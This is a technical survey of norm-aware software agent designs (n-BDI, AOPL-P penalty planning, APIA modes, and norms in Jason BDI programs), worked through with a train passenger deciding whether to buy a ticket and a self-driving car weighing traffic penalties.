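The function `u` converts a desire into the cost the agent would accept to satisfy it, and `h` converts the difference back to a degree between 0 and 1. Criado Pacheco requires only that neither function decreases. In the simplest case, `u` leaves the desire unchanged and `h` turns negative results into zero. The passenger's intention to buy a ticket is then 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60 on the calm day and 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.51 (calculated from unrounded values) on the rushed day. Boarding at once would satisfy her desire to be punctual, but the degree of that desire is only 4 / 60 = 0.07. The agent carries out the plan with the highest degree, so she buys a ticket on both days.

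The price of the ticket has counted against it twice, in her self-interest and in the cost of the plan. A designer who wanted to count the price only once would have to leave it out of one of them.

### Coherence as a test of norms

An agent may learn of norms that contradict one another, or be unsure whether an instance of a norm is still active. In *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, an earlier paper by Criado, Argente and colleagues, the agent decides which instances to accept by how well they fit with its beliefs and with one another. The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who treats coherence as a problem of dividing statements into those to accept and those to reject.

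The statements form a graph. A positive link joins two statements that support each other, and the agent satisfies it by accepting both or rejecting both. A negative link joins two that conflict, and the agent satisfies it by accepting one and rejecting the other. The best division of the statements into accepted and rejected is the one whose satisfied links have the greatest total strength.

How strongly two instances conflict depends on their degrees:

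| Conflict | Value of the link | With degrees 0.8 and 0.6 | With degrees 0.3 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation and prohibition | −(the smaller degree) | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Obligation and permission not to | 1 − (sum of the degrees) | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Prohibition and permission | 1 − (sum of the degrees) | −0.4 | +0.3 |

An obligation and a prohibition of the same thing always conflict. A permission conflicts with an obligation or a prohibition of the same thing only if their degrees add up to more than 1.

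Suppose the passenger has an instance of the ticket obligation with a degree of 0.8. She has also heard that travel is free today, which gives her a permission to ride without a ticket with a degree of 0.6. Let her belief that she is travelling support the obligation with a strength of 0.7 and the permission with a strength of 0.3. If she takes that belief as given, she has four choices:

| Accepted | Links satisfied | Total |
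|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.7 + 0.3 | 1.0 |
| The obligation | 0.7 + 0.4 | 1.1 |
| The permission | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Neither | None | 0 |

She accepts the obligation and rejects the permission. If the degree of the permission were 0.3, the conflict would shrink to −0.1, and accepting both would give the highest total. She would then hold both that she must have a ticket and that she needn't, but she would still pursue the ticket, because permissions don't create desires in n-BDI.

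Coherence also lets the agent drop obligations that have expired. The bridge rules in the earlier design can add an instance of a norm but not delete one, so an obligation would remain after it expired. With coherence, support for the instance weakens as the agent becomes surer that the obligation has expired, until the instance falls on the rejected side of the best division.

The coherence test can be no more reliable than the degrees it receives, which the earlier paper calculates by averaging. With equal weights, the activation score is the mean of the certainty that the condition holds, the certainty that the norm hasn't expired and the degree of the norm itself. If a norm is definitely in force and hasn't expired, but its condition has only a 5% chance of holding, its score is still (0.05 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.68.

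In the thesis, the agent applies the coherence test later, after adding the desires that its norms produce, and removes whatever conflicts. This comparison therefore includes the agent's own desires, whereas the earlier test covers only beliefs and norms.

### Acts that count as other acts

To obey the ticket norm, the passenger has to know what counts as having a ticket. In many cities, she can get one by holding her phone against a reader. The philosopher John Searle would call this physical act a brute fact. It gives her a valid ticket only because of the operator's rules, which makes having a ticket an institutional fact.

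A constitutive norm links the two. In Searle's form, one thing counts as another in a certain context. In Criado Pacheco's example, driving faster than 50 km/h in a Spanish town counts as a driving offence. Such norms also keep other norms short. If looking at a book during an exam and looking at another player's cards both count as cheating, one prohibition on cheating covers both.

For the fare example, a constitutive norm has five parts:

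| Part | In the fare example |
|---|---|
| Institution | The city's transport system |
| Activation condition | The reader is in service |
| Expiration condition | The reader is out of service |
| Brute fact | She has held her phone against the reader |
| Institutional fact | She has a valid ticket |

Once the agent has used the reader, she can infer that she has a ticket and has met her obligation. She can also infer that using the reader would satisfy her desire for a ticket. Without the constitutive norm, she could adopt the obligation but find no plan for it, because none of her actions is called "having a ticket".

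The instance also has a relevance, which depends on how sure she is that the reader works and that she belongs to the institution. If the light on the reader flickers, she can be only partly confident that she has paid. Criado Pacheco believes that n-BDI was the first norm-aware agent architecture to include constitutive norms explicitly.

### What the experiments measured

One experiment in the thesis tests how well agents estimate salience from experts' opinions. It simulates 100 agents, 100 norms and between 5 and 50 experts of varying accuracy, and runs each simulation 1,000 times. Each norm has a true salience, and the experts report it with random errors. The table gives the average relative error for three methods:

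| Number of experts | Robust average | Average weighted by reputation | Most reputable expert only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.9% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 13.0% | 18.1% |
| 50 | 6.2% | 7.2% | 14.6% |

Most of the benefit comes from asking several experts. Reducing the influence of outliers adds at most about one percentage point, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two averages overlap for every number of experts. An agent that was very good at judging reputations could do as well by listening only to the best expert.

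Combining the experts' opinions is bound to help because their errors average zero. If every expert worked for the operator and exaggerated the importance of tickets, asking fifty would be no better than asking five.

A second set of experiments compares agents with different weights. In the 2013 version, each of the 1,000 runs has up to ten random norms, with up to ten instances per norm. Seven agents share the same ten goals and beliefs, and differ only in which of the three factors they consider. Criado and colleagues call an agent egoist if it considers only self-interest, cautious if it considers only sanctions and rewards, and emotional if it considers only shame and fear.

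Of these three, the egoist ignored the most norms and the emotional agent obeyed the most. The egoist and cautious agents violated about as many as they obeyed. These results follow from the set-up, because random norms are as likely to help an agent's goals as to hinder them, and shame can only count in favour of obeying. When every norm had a salience above 0.5, the emotional agent obeyed nearly all of them, and Criado and colleagues advise against using such an agent then. Doubling the threshold to 0.2 mainly affected agents that considered several factors, because averaging conflicting motives brings willingness closer to zero.

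They also ran the traffic example 1,000 times, varying which of ten areas had the biggest crowds, the highest fines and the most traffic. The egoist assistant never decided to slow down because of the norm, while the cautious and emotional ones never decided to break it. An assistant that considered both sanctions and emotions was the most law-abiding.

Criado and colleagues conclude that an agent's decisions can be predicted from its personality. The experiments support that, but they don't show that a person with the same personality would decide similarly, which matters if users are to hand over decisions to such an assistant. They left tests with human participants for future work.

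### Salience from other agents' behaviour

An agent could judge a norm's importance from what others do instead of relying on experts. Agents built on EMIL-A, an architecture by Giulia Andrighetto, Rosaria Conte and colleagues, recognise norms from observed behaviour as well as from messages. n-BDI takes its definition of salience from the same group. According to Criado and colleagues, EMIL agents at first obeyed every norm they recognised, whatever their own goals. A later version lets them decide whether to obey a norm by comparing the expected utilities of complying and violating.

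If the passenger judged the norm's salience by observation, it would change with conditions on the platform. If she considers all three factors, she buys a ticket on the rushed day as long as the norm's salience is above about 0.32. A few weeks of watching other people travel without paying might lower it below that, and she would start boarding without a ticket even though the fine and the number of inspections hadn't changed.

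Her observations may mislead her, though. Someone who walks past the ticket machine may be dodging the fare or may have a season ticket. An expert can tell her which, but then she has to trust the expert. The two sources could be combined, since both produce a degree that the rest of n-BDI can use.

### A norm, a belief about a norm and a norm about beliefs

Degrees can hide a difference between three situations, which a logic with one operator for obligation (`O`) and another for belief (`B`) keeps apart:

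| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `O(ticket)` | The passenger must have a ticket. |
| `B O(ticket)` | She believes that she must have a ticket. |
| `O(report \| B invalid)` | If she believes that her ticket is invalid, she must report it. |

A norm requiring a ticket can apply to a passenger who doesn't believe it does. If she wrongly believes that her employer has arranged free travel, she travels without a ticket and violates the norm unknowingly. She may also believe the norm applies when it doesn't, and pay on a day when travel is free.

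The third is a norm whose condition is a belief. A passenger with an invalid ticket who thinks it is valid doesn't violate this norm by keeping quiet, though she may be violating the ticket norm. A passenger with a valid ticket who thinks it is invalid must report it. An inspector who checked only tickets couldn't tell which of them had complied.

n-BDI represents the second situation. Everything in its norm contexts is the agent's own estimate, and a low relevance means that the agent doubts that the norm applies, not that it would escape a fine. The third is harder to express. In the thesis, a norm's activation condition has to be a statement about the world or about institutional facts, in a language without an operator for belief. The agent's beliefs come in only when it judges whether that condition holds. A designer could add a predicate such as `thinks_invalid(Ticket)`, but would then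 have to keep it in step with the belief context. The Dignum interpreter faced a similar problem with norms about an agent's own intentions, and solved it with potential deontic events.

### Where the degrees come from

n-BDI specifies how to combine degrees but mostly takes the degrees themselves as given. A weather service supplies the 75% chance of heavy rain, and the user supplies his desires. The thesis leaves salience to the experts and calls estimating it beyond its scope. In 2013, Criado and colleagues assume that whoever designed the system of norms has set it. In the earlier paper, Criado and colleagues acknowledge that previous versions relied on the agent's designer to set the weights in advance, and leave a better method for later.

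The degrees also measure different things. In the earlier paper, the degree of a norm may be the reputation of whoever reported it, the extent to which others accept it or the utility the agent expects from it. The formula then averages this degree with the certainty that the norm's condition holds, although a reputation of 0.7 and a 70% chance of rain have no common scale.

Small differences in the values can change a close decision. The assistant slows down because its willingness of 0.12 is just above the threshold of 0.1. If the driver had put his dislike of slowing down at 0.95 rather than 0.9, willingness would have been 0.10 and the assistant would have ignored the norm. Few people could say whether 0.9 or 0.95 describes them better.

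## Penalty points in planning: the AOPL-P framework

In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) attach a penalty of one to three points to each obligation or prohibition. The penalties build on common judgements, such as the view that running a stop sign is worse than driving slightly too fast. The agent may break any of these norms but plans to keep its total penalty low. They intend the framework for agents on urgent missions, such as rescues, that can succeed only by breaking some norms, and for simulated people on whom policymakers can test a new rule.

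The framework is a planner written in answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming. The programmer describes the actions, the starting situation, the goal and the norms as logical rules. A solver looks for sets of statements that satisfy all the rules, and each set describes a complete plan. The planner was developed from work on agents with intentions, but it is not a BDI agent because it has no deliberation cycle and keeps no intentions.

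### APIA, the intention-based ancestor

In *APIA*, Meyer and Inclezan (2021) started from the AIA architecture, whose agents they describe as BDI agents. Either an AIA agent ignores norms, or its programmer makes forbidden actions impossible.

APIA adds intermediate attitudes toward norms by changing the agent's goal. A controller who wants the agent to achieve `f` within the norms gives it the goal `policy_compliant(f)`. A plan that breaks a norm does not achieve this goal unless the agent performs a special "ignore" action alongside the action that breaks the norm. The controller decides whether the agent may use "ignore" actions, and whether it must use them as rarely as possible.

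In one example, Alice is on her way to greet Bob when she sees that he is busy. The norms permit her to greet a busy person if she has knocked, and don't cover greeting one without knocking. In "paranoid" mode she performs only explicitly permitted actions, so she makes a new plan that includes a knock. In "best effort" mode she does the same, because she prefers a compliant plan when there is one. In "utilitarian" mode she walks in without knocking. If Bob is her supervisor and a norm forbids her to disturb him, she waits in paranoid mode but greets him anyway in the other two modes.

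The best-effort Alice minimizes her ignore actions but doesn't consider how serious each violation is. The 2025 planner does consider this, but it lacks APIA's loop. It works out a whole plan from what it knows at the start, whereas Alice can change her plan when she finds Bob busy. Inclezan, Harders and Tummala named a return to intention-based agents as future work in *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*.

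### A speeding norm with graded penalties

Tummala and Inclezan write norms in an extended version of AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, which Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo introduced in 2008. An AOPL statement makes an action permitted or not permitted, or obliges the agent to perform an action or refrain from it. The extension, AOPL-P, adds penalties. For roads with a limit below 55 mph, the speeding norm looks like this, with `S` for the car's speed and `L` for the limit between places `A` and `B`:

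```
r1(A,B,S,L): normally ¬permitted(drive(A,B,S))
             if speed_limit(A,B,L), S > L + 5, L < 55

penalty(r1(A,B,S,L), 1) if S - L < 10
penalty(r1(A,B,S,L), 2) if S - L >= 10, S - L < 20
penalty(r1(A,B,S,L), 3) if S - L >= 20
```

On a road with a limit of 25 mph, the agent can drive at 30 without penalty. It gets one penalty point at 32, two at 40 and three at 45. The penalty stays at three points for any speed 20 mph or more over the limit, including 85.

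The word "normally" makes the norm defeasible. Another defeasible norm, `r7`, permits driving through a green light. The two norms conflict when a car approaches a green light at 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. The designer resolves the conflict with the statement `prefer(r1, r7)`, which makes the speeding norm override the permission. A norm without "normally" is strict and always overrides the defeasible norms that conflict with it. Strictness only determines when a norm applies, so the agent can still violate either kind if it accepts the penalty points.

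The agent incurs a penalty in three ways:

- It performs an action that is not permitted.
- It omits an action that it is obliged to perform.
- It performs an action that it is obliged not to perform.

The program checks every applicable norm at every time step and adds up the penalty points. An action that breaks two norms therefore adds both penalties to the total, and neglecting an obligation for three steps adds three times as many points as neglecting it for one.

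### The driving problem

A self-driving car has to get from location 6 to location 10 on a map of fourteen locations. A "Do not enter" sign stands on the direct route, and a school bus will be stopped on the other route when the car gets there. Driving from one location to the next takes 5 time units above 55 mph, 10 units at 36 to 55 mph and 15 units at lower speeds. Stopping takes 2 units.

In an emergency, the car takes the direct route:

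| Stretch | Speed | Limit | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 45 | 15 | 10 | 3 for speeding, 3 for ignoring the sign |
| 8 to 7 | 85 | 45 | 5 | 3 for speeding |
| 7 to 9 | 45 | 15 | 10 | 3 for speeding |
| 9 to 10 | 85 | 25 | 5 | 3 for speeding |
| Total | | | 30 | 15 |

Otherwise it takes the longer route through 11, 12, 14 and 13, follows the speed norms and stops for the bus. The trip takes 67 units and incurs no penalty points.

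In the emergency plan, the car stays at 45 mph on the two slower stretches, although driving at 85 would save 10 more units and add no penalty points. Tummala and Inclezan don't explain why. In their other published emergency plan, the car also drives at 45 on a road with a limit of 15, so the program may contain a cap that they don't mention.

The planner puts time and penalty points in a strict order of priority instead of trading one off against the other. In emergency mode, it finds the fastest plans and uses points only to break ties. If the map had a 31-unit route with no penalty points, the planner would still choose the 30-unit route with 15 points. Outside emergencies, it minimizes points first and then time, so it would accept any delay to avoid a single point.

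### Penalties and hard constraints

Under this ranking, a car in an emergency would not stop for people in the road. In another test problem, pedestrians are crossing at location 5 on the way from 6 to 4. The fastest plan that includes a stop takes 5 + 2 + 10 = 17 time units, and driving on would take 15. A higher penalty would not protect the pedestrians, because in an emergency any saving of time outweighs any number of penalty points.

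Tummala and Inclezan therefore add a hard constraint that makes the solver reject every plan that incurs a high penalty. They give the norms about pedestrians and school buses a penalty of, say, 50 points and label this value as high. The exact number no longer matters, since no accepted plan includes it. Driving into people is thus regimented, or ruled out entirely, while speeding is only regulated, so a plan can still include it and incur the penalty.

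If every available action harms someone, as in the trolley problem, a hard constraint leaves the solver with no acceptable plan. For such cases, Tummala and Inclezan suggest replacing the constraint with an instruction to minimise high penalties before anything else. Both versions produce the same plan whenever a harmless one exists.

Both versions protect people only from violations the designer has labelled. Driving at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone also endangers pedestrians, including any missing from the planner's information, but it counts as ordinary speeding and carries a three-point penalty.

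### Safe, normal and risky modes

The planner replaces an earlier one without penalties, which Harders and Inclezan (2023) presented in *Plan Selection Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*. The earlier planner's controller chose among three behaviour modes. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) illustrates these modes with a mining robot that ought to collect gold, silver and iron in that order. The robot must also stay on low-risk squares in safe mode and avoid high-risk squares in normal mode.

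| Mode | Violations | What the agent looks for | Steps in the mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | None | The largest share of explicitly permitted actions, then the shortest plan | 14 |
| Normal | None | The shortest plan, then the largest share of explicitly permitted actions | 12 |
| Risky | Any | The shortest plan | 7 |

The risky robot saves steps by crossing any square and collecting the ores out of order. Glaze and Inclezan also let a human switch modes during a mission. If a robot starts in safe mode and changes to normal mode after three steps and to risky mode after seven, it collects everything in ten steps.

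Counting steps and permitted actions can lead to strange plans. Inclezan and colleagues describe a cautious agent, similar to the safe one, that took ten steps through a building when four would have been enough. It detoured to unlock a door because unlocking doors was explicitly permitted and so improved its score. In their traffic tests, some law-abiding cars drove at 5 mph on a 25 mph street because a slow step counts the same as a fast one.

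Risky mode, by contrast, treats all violations alike, so a driving agent that can exceed the speed limit by 5 or by 50 mph in the same number of steps has no reason to choose the smaller offence.

### The two experiments

Tummala and Inclezan compared their planner with the 2023 system on the same computer, averaging ten runs of each problem. In the Rooms domain, an agent has to reach a room in a building with locked doors, one-way doors, fires and contamination. Across fourteen problems, the new planner took less than 0.5 seconds and the old one took between 2 and 4. Both found plans of the same length for every problem. Tummala and Inclezan attribute the speedup to simpler calculations, since the old system computes percentages of permitted actions.

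In the Traffic domain, the new planner took about 4 to 19 seconds on thirteen problems, whereas the old system took less than 2, because the new one also looks for the best speed on each stretch of road. Adding more speeds slows it further. On the first problem, the time in non-emergency mode rose from 3.9 seconds with six speeds to 10.0 with eight. A revised version took about 2.6 to 6 seconds by considering a norm only at steps where the agent could physically perform the action concerned. That is still slow for a map of fourteen locations, and a real car would have to replan whenever somebody stepped into the road.

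The new planner takes longer to find a plan, but Tummala and Inclezan consider its plans better. In the problem with the pedestrians, the old system's risky car drives straight through the crossing, endangering them. Its plan has two steps instead of three, but it drives the last stretch at 15 mph and so arrives later, after 20 time units instead of 17 by the new system's measure.

The comparison somewhat favours the new planner, because the old one has no information about how long an action takes. The comparison shows that time and severity are worth including, but it does not show that three levels of severity are enough or that people would agree with the resulting choices.

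### Who sets the points

Tummala and Inclezan leave domain and ethics experts to set the penalty points, and use their own scale only as an illustration. In an earlier proposal, *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming* (2023), Tummala asked whether actions that nobody had thought to list should carry a default penalty, and whether an agent should be disabled once its total penalty passes a maximum. The 2025 planner has neither feature, so a prohibition without a penalty statement does not affect the plan.

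Because the planner adds up penalty points, the experts have to decide how much worse one violation is than another, not just which is worse. A three-point violation counts the same as three one-point violations, even if nobody intended that. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) set penalties for a program that schedules hospital nurses. Leaving a shift short of staff adds 5 points plus one for each missing nurse, and overriding a nurse's preference adds 3. They gave understaffing the higher penalty because it threatens the hospital's work. But one missing nurse adds 6 points and three overridden preferences add 9, so a scheduler that minimises the total would leave a shift one nurse short to satisfy three preferences. Only a separate hard constraint stops it from leaving a shift with nobody.

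This happens because the agent's only reason to comply with a rule is to avoid penalty points, so enough small gains can outweigh a serious violation. However, the planner does not trade points off against time. It accepts any delay to avoid a single point in normal conditions, and no delay to avoid one in an emergency. ν-BDI allows for cases in between because it combines the value of a plan and the penalties for its violations in one sum.

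Penalty points make it possible to trace a decision to a norm. Merhout and Inclezan's program answers a question such as "Why does Zelda have Saturday off?" by making a new schedule in which she works that day and reporting the penalties that appear. In a survey of twelve people, nine immediately understood each of two such explanations, though five wanted more information about the second. According to that explanation, all possible schedules would violate a norm, but the program had not established this, because the solver had stopped searching after a time limit and used the best schedule it had found.

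### Ambiguous norms

The planner is guaranteed to find the best plan only if the norms are consistent and unambiguous, meaning that there is exactly one answer to what they require in every situation. Without the statement `prefer(r1, r7)`, there would be two answers for a speeding car at a green light. In one, the speeding norm applies, and in the other, the green light permits the car to drive at that speed.

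A solver that minimises penalty points could use the second answer and incur none, so the agent would resolve every ambiguity in its own favour. Tummala and Inclezan regard ambiguity as a flaw in the norms and leave it for later work. They rely on methods from *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan, 2023) to find such flaws before the agent uses the norms. This approach suits a set of eleven norms written by one designer better than it suits traffic law, where courts regularly have to decide what a rule means.

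### The passenger's points

For the fare example, the designer can write the ticket norm as a strict prohibition and give it three points:

```
fare: ¬permitted(board) if ¬has_ticket
penalty(fare, 3)
```

The planner also needs times. Suppose the journey takes 30 minutes, including any wait for the train to leave, and the next train arrives 20 minutes later:

| Plan | Calm day | Rushed day |
|---|---|---|
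| Buy a ticket, then board | 30 minutes, 0 points | 50 minutes, 0 points |
| Board without a ticket | 30 minutes, 3 points | 30 minutes, 3 points |

In non-emergency mode, the passenger buys a ticket on both days. She would do so even if there were no inspectors, because she incurs the points whether or not anyone catches her. In emergency mode, she buys a ticket on the calm day, when both plans take the same time, and boards without one on the rushed day. Raising the penalty from 3 points to 3,000 would not change these choices. The ticket price, the fine of 60 and the 10% chance of an inspection do not affect her choice unless the designer uses them to set the points or adds money as another criterion.

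The passenger's controller sets her mode, so the controller has to judge whether the day is an emergency, such as a dying relative, or just a nine o'clock meeting. Tummala and Inclezan describe another mode that needs less judgement, in which the agent minimises penalty points within a time limit. On the rushed day, the passenger boards without a ticket if she has 40 minutes to get to work, but buys one if she has an hour.

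Suppose the doors are closing when she reaches the platform, and she could catch the train only by forcing them open and perhaps injuring someone. If the designer has assigned that violation a high penalty and kept the hard constraint, she waits for the next train, even when her relative is dying.

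## Adding norms to an unmodified BDI language: the public transport case

Most of the designs so far require programmers to adopt a new language or planner, or to modify an existing interpreter. Winikoff and colleagues argue that norms will become mainstream in agent software only if programmers can easily add them to the languages they already use. Their method leaves the platform unchanged and turns each norm into plans that the agent can choose between.

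They want a norm-aware agent to have three abilities:

1. It can add steps to a plan in order to comply, such as buying a ticket.
2. It can violate a norm knowingly, having considered the consequences.
3. It can choose a different plan because of a norm. For example, it may drive because the ticket or the fine makes the train too expensive.

### The journey to work as a tree

The method starts from a goal-plan tree, which shows all the ways an agent's plans could achieve a goal. Each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, and the agent needs only one of them. Each plan branches into its steps, which are actions or further goals, and the agent has to complete them all. The agent in the example wants to get to work:

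```
GOAL go to work
  PLAN walk (if close enough)      [slow, sustainable]
  PLAN share a ride                [fast, high cost]
  PLAN drive (if it has a car)     [fast, medium cost]
  PLAN use public transport        [medium speed, sustainable]
       1. go to the station
       2. board the train
       3. wait until the destination
       4. get off
```

The labels in square brackets are valuings, which describe what counts for or against an option.

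### Turning a norm into plans

The programmer first turns the norm into a small tree of its own, with one plan for violating it, one for complying and one for when it doesn't apply:

```
GOAL deal with the ticket norm
  PLAN violate (if a passenger)             [cost of fine, reputation loss]
       do nothing
  PLAN comply (if a passenger)              [cost of ticket, public good]
       buy a ticket
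  PLAN not applicable (if not a passenger)
       do nothing
```

The parts of the norm determine what goes where. Its attributes, here being a passenger, become the conditions on the plans. Its aim becomes the step in the compliant plan, and its "or else" becomes a valuing of the violating plan. A prohibition on an action also gives three plans, but with the steps the other way round:

| Plan | "Must" norm | "Must not" norm |
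|---|---|---|
| Violate | Do nothing. | Perform the forbidden action. |
| Comply | Perform the action or achieve the state. | Do nothing. |
| Not applicable | Do nothing. | Perform the action. |

Next, the programmer links this tree to the agent's own plans. The link for an obligation goes at a point where the agent can still comply. If the operator sells tickets online, the link can go at the start of the public transport plan, but if only machines at the station sell them, it has to go between reaching the station and boarding. The Dignum interpreter needed potential deontic events to raise the ticket obligation early enough, whereas here the programmer sets the timing by hand.

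For a prohibition, the programmer replaces every occurrence of the forbidden action with a link. If a norm forbids phone calls on trains, the norm's tree determines whether the agent makes a call at the point where it otherwise would have. The compliant plan does nothing but still counts as a success, so a later step that needs information from the call would go ahead without it.

### Choosing by valuings

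The third step is to attach the valuings, and the fourth is to have the agent use them when it chooses a plan. The term "valuing" comes from Bertram Malle, who studied how people explain behaviour. A valuing belongs to a particular option, unlike a value such as concern for society, which influences behaviour in general. A preference compares options by their valuings, and the agent's values can affect the comparison.

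The agent in the example prefers faster options. If it values sustainability, it treats a sustainable option as one step faster than it is. Between equally fast options, it prefers the cheaper one after multiplying any spending on the public good, such as a train fare, by a weight. The weight is below 1 if the agent values such spending and at least 1 if it doesn't.

Winikoff and colleagues set a high cost at 3, a medium cost at 2, the ticket at 1 and the anticipated fine, which reflects the amount and the chance of having to pay it, at 1.5. They don't require the agent to multiply the two, because people tend not to reason that way.

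The agent also adds the norm's valuings to those of the public transport plan. Otherwise the train would seem free when the agent chose how to travel, and the agent would find out about the ticket only after ruling out the car.

Finally, the agent chooses one of the best options, where an option is "best" if the agent prefers no other available option to it. The agent's preferences need not rank every pair of options, but they must not be circular.

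The "reputation loss" label has no effect in this example because the preference rules are based only on speed and cost. A valuing has an effect only if the programmer writes a preference that uses it.

### The program in Jason

In simplified form, the two trees become these Jason plans:

```
+!go_to_work : near & best(work, walk)        <- !walk.
+!go_to_work : best(work, rideshare)          <- !share_ride.
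+!go_to_work : have(car) & best(work, drive)  <- !drive.
+!go_to_work : best(work, transit)
   <- !ticket_norm; !at(station); !board(train); !ride; !get_off.
```

+!ticket_norm : passenger & best(norm, violate)  <- true.
+!ticket_norm : passenger & best(norm, comply)   <- !buy(ticket).
+!ticket_norm : not passenger                    <- true.
```

The subgoal `!ticket_norm` links the travel plan to the norm and, unlike a fixed `!have(ticket)` step, lets the agent decide whether to get a ticket. Jason also lets a programmer leave the travel plan unchanged and write a separate rule that suspends the journey, posts the norm's goal and then resumes it.

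The preferences take two rules, one for speed and one for cost when speeds are equal:

```
pref(A, B) :- speed(A, SA) & speed(B, SB) & SA > SB.
pref(A, B) :- speed(A, S) & speed(B, S) &
              cost(A, CA) & cost(B, CB) & CA < CB.
```

The condition `best` then checks that no applicable plan for the same goal has a valuing that the agent prefers.

The platform stays the same, but the agent's program gets longer because the programmer has to record each plan's name, goal, context condition and valuings as beliefs, and add `best` wherever the agent should choose by preference. Winikoff and colleagues expect that software could generate most of this code from the trees, but not the preferences.

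The method also works without Jason's special features, and some other platforms make it easier. In an extension of the language SARL, a context condition can have a value from 0 to 1, and the agent selects the plan with the highest value. The platform JACK lets a separate plan choose which plan to use.

### Testing the three abilities

Winikoff and colleagues implemented the example and reported what the agent does in six situations. In all six, the agent lives too far from work to walk.

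| Situation | Weight on public-good spending | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| It has a car. | Not relevant | Drives |
| It has no car. | Not relevant | Shares a ride |
| It values sustainability, and the norm doesn't apply to it. | Not relevant | Takes the train |
| It values sustainability. | 0.5 | Buys a ticket and takes the train |
| It values sustainability. | 2 | Takes the train without a ticket |
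| It values sustainability and has a car, and driving is cheaper than usual. | 1 | Drives |

The last three rows test the three abilities in order. With a weight of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5, which is less than the anticipated fine of 1.5, so the agent buys one. With a weight of 2, the ticket counts as 2, so the agent risks the fine. The agent would buy a ticket at any weight below 1.5, even though a weight between 1 and 1.5 represents an agent that doesn't value public-good spending.

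In the last row, driving has to cost less than 1 for the agent to choose it over buying a ticket. At the usual driving cost of 2, the agent would take the train. Without the norm, the train would cost nothing and the agent would take it in either case, so the norm changes the agent's choice of plan only when driving costs less than 1.

Winikoff and colleagues also made several changes to check that norms are easy to modify. They only had to redefine `passenger` to exempt young children, and people over 65 outside peak hours. Concession tickets, which are valid only with a card, required a new norm. This norm needed four plans because a passenger can violate it by travelling without a ticket or by using a concession ticket without the card. The only existing code they changed was the link and the definition of `passenger`.

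Another change lets agents work from home, but a norm limits this to three days a week. An agent that has used up its three days sets off for the office. If the journey fails and the agent is running late for a meeting, it works from home anyway, because it cares more about being on time than about the limit.

These tests show that the method can produce all three behaviours in one small program. They do not show how fast the method runs or how it handles programs with many interacting norms, so Winikoff and colleagues list a larger system as future work.

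### When preferences are incomplete or conflict

Suppose a passenger can't say whether she would rather pay for a ticket or risk her reputation. Neither option is preferable to the other, so both count as best, and Jason uses whichever plan comes first in the program. The published code puts the plan for violating the norm first, so an undecided agent travels without a ticket. The programmer could change this by putting the compliant plan first.

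Conflicting preferences have a worse effect. Suppose the programmer writes "prefer the faster option" and "prefer the cheaper option" as separate rules, without giving either priority. On the rushed day in the fare example, boarding at once is faster, but buying a ticket is cheaper than paying the anticipated fine. Each option is preferred to the other, so neither is best. The agent then has no applicable plan for the norm's goal, so that goal fails and the travel plan fails too.

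Circles can also come from a single rule that seems reasonable. Suppose an agent prefers the faster option if it saves at least ten minutes, and otherwise the cheaper one:

| Option | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | 20 minutes | 6 |
| Train | 28 minutes | 3 |
| Walk | 36 minutes | 0 |

The agent prefers taking the train to driving, and it prefers walking to taking the train, because each switch saves money and adds only eight minutes. But it prefers driving to walking, because driving is sixteen minutes faster. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent has no best option and stays at home. Winikoff and colleagues rule out cyclic preferences, but the programmer has to make sure that none occur.

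### Valuings compared with a single score

A single score avoids both problems because any two numbers can be compared and their order can't be circular. Winikoff and Frank Dignum had used one in an earlier project. *No Pizza for You* (2017), by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, describes a care robot that chooses a meal for its user. They annotate the robot's goal-plan tree with numbers for values such as health, wealth and sustainability. Each value has a target level and matters more the further it falls below that level.

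An external solver then finds the path through the whole tree with the best weighted sum, so one choice can make up for another. For example, eating pizza lowers the user's health by 5 points, but walking to the shop to fetch it restores 4. Jason again needs no modification.

The weighted sum requires someone to decide how many points of health are worth a point of wealth. With valuings, the designer can leave such questions open or use a simple order such as speed before cost. Under that order, however, no saving of money can make up for losing even one step of speed. The 2026 method also allows a weighted sum.

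Valuings can also help an agent explain its decisions. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, presents a program that answers "why did you do X?" questions using a goal-plan tree with valuings. In their example, Jo can get bad coffee from a kitchen, good coffee from Ann's office or very good but expensive coffee from a shop. If he goes to the shop, the program explains that he had money, that Ann was out and that he prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.

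In a survey, 109 people ranked five explanations of such a choice. They gave the highest rankings to one that combined a valuing with relevant beliefs and one that compared the options specifically (for instance, that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's). In a second survey, about a software assistant, explanations that included valuings again tended to rank higher. Both surveys measured which explanations people preferred, not whether they understood the agent better, and neither was about breaking a norm.

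The advantage comes from keeping speed, cost and quality separate. A program with a single score can do this too if it stores the amounts before adding them. Cranefield and colleagues also cite easier explanation as a reason for using values, even though their solver adds them up.

### Prohibitions on states

The main gap in the method is its handling of norms that forbid a state, such as being on a train without a ticket. To obey such a norm, the agent would need look-ahead, the ability to predict the effects of its actions. BDI platforms lack this because their plans list actions but not their effects.

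Winikoff and colleagues suggest instead forbidding the action that leads to the state, so that a passenger without a ticket must not board. They acknowledge that the two norms aren't equivalent. A passenger whose ticket expires during the journey is on the train without a valid ticket, even though she had one when she boarded.

Some earlier designs do check for forbidden states, but only because the programmer gives them more information. Alechina and colleagues assume that an N-2APL agent can list every effect of a plan, and Meneguzzi and colleagues give ν-BDI an explicit model of what each action changes. With such information, software could also find the places where a plan needs a link to a norm, but Winikoff and colleagues doubt that this benefit alone would justify the extra work.

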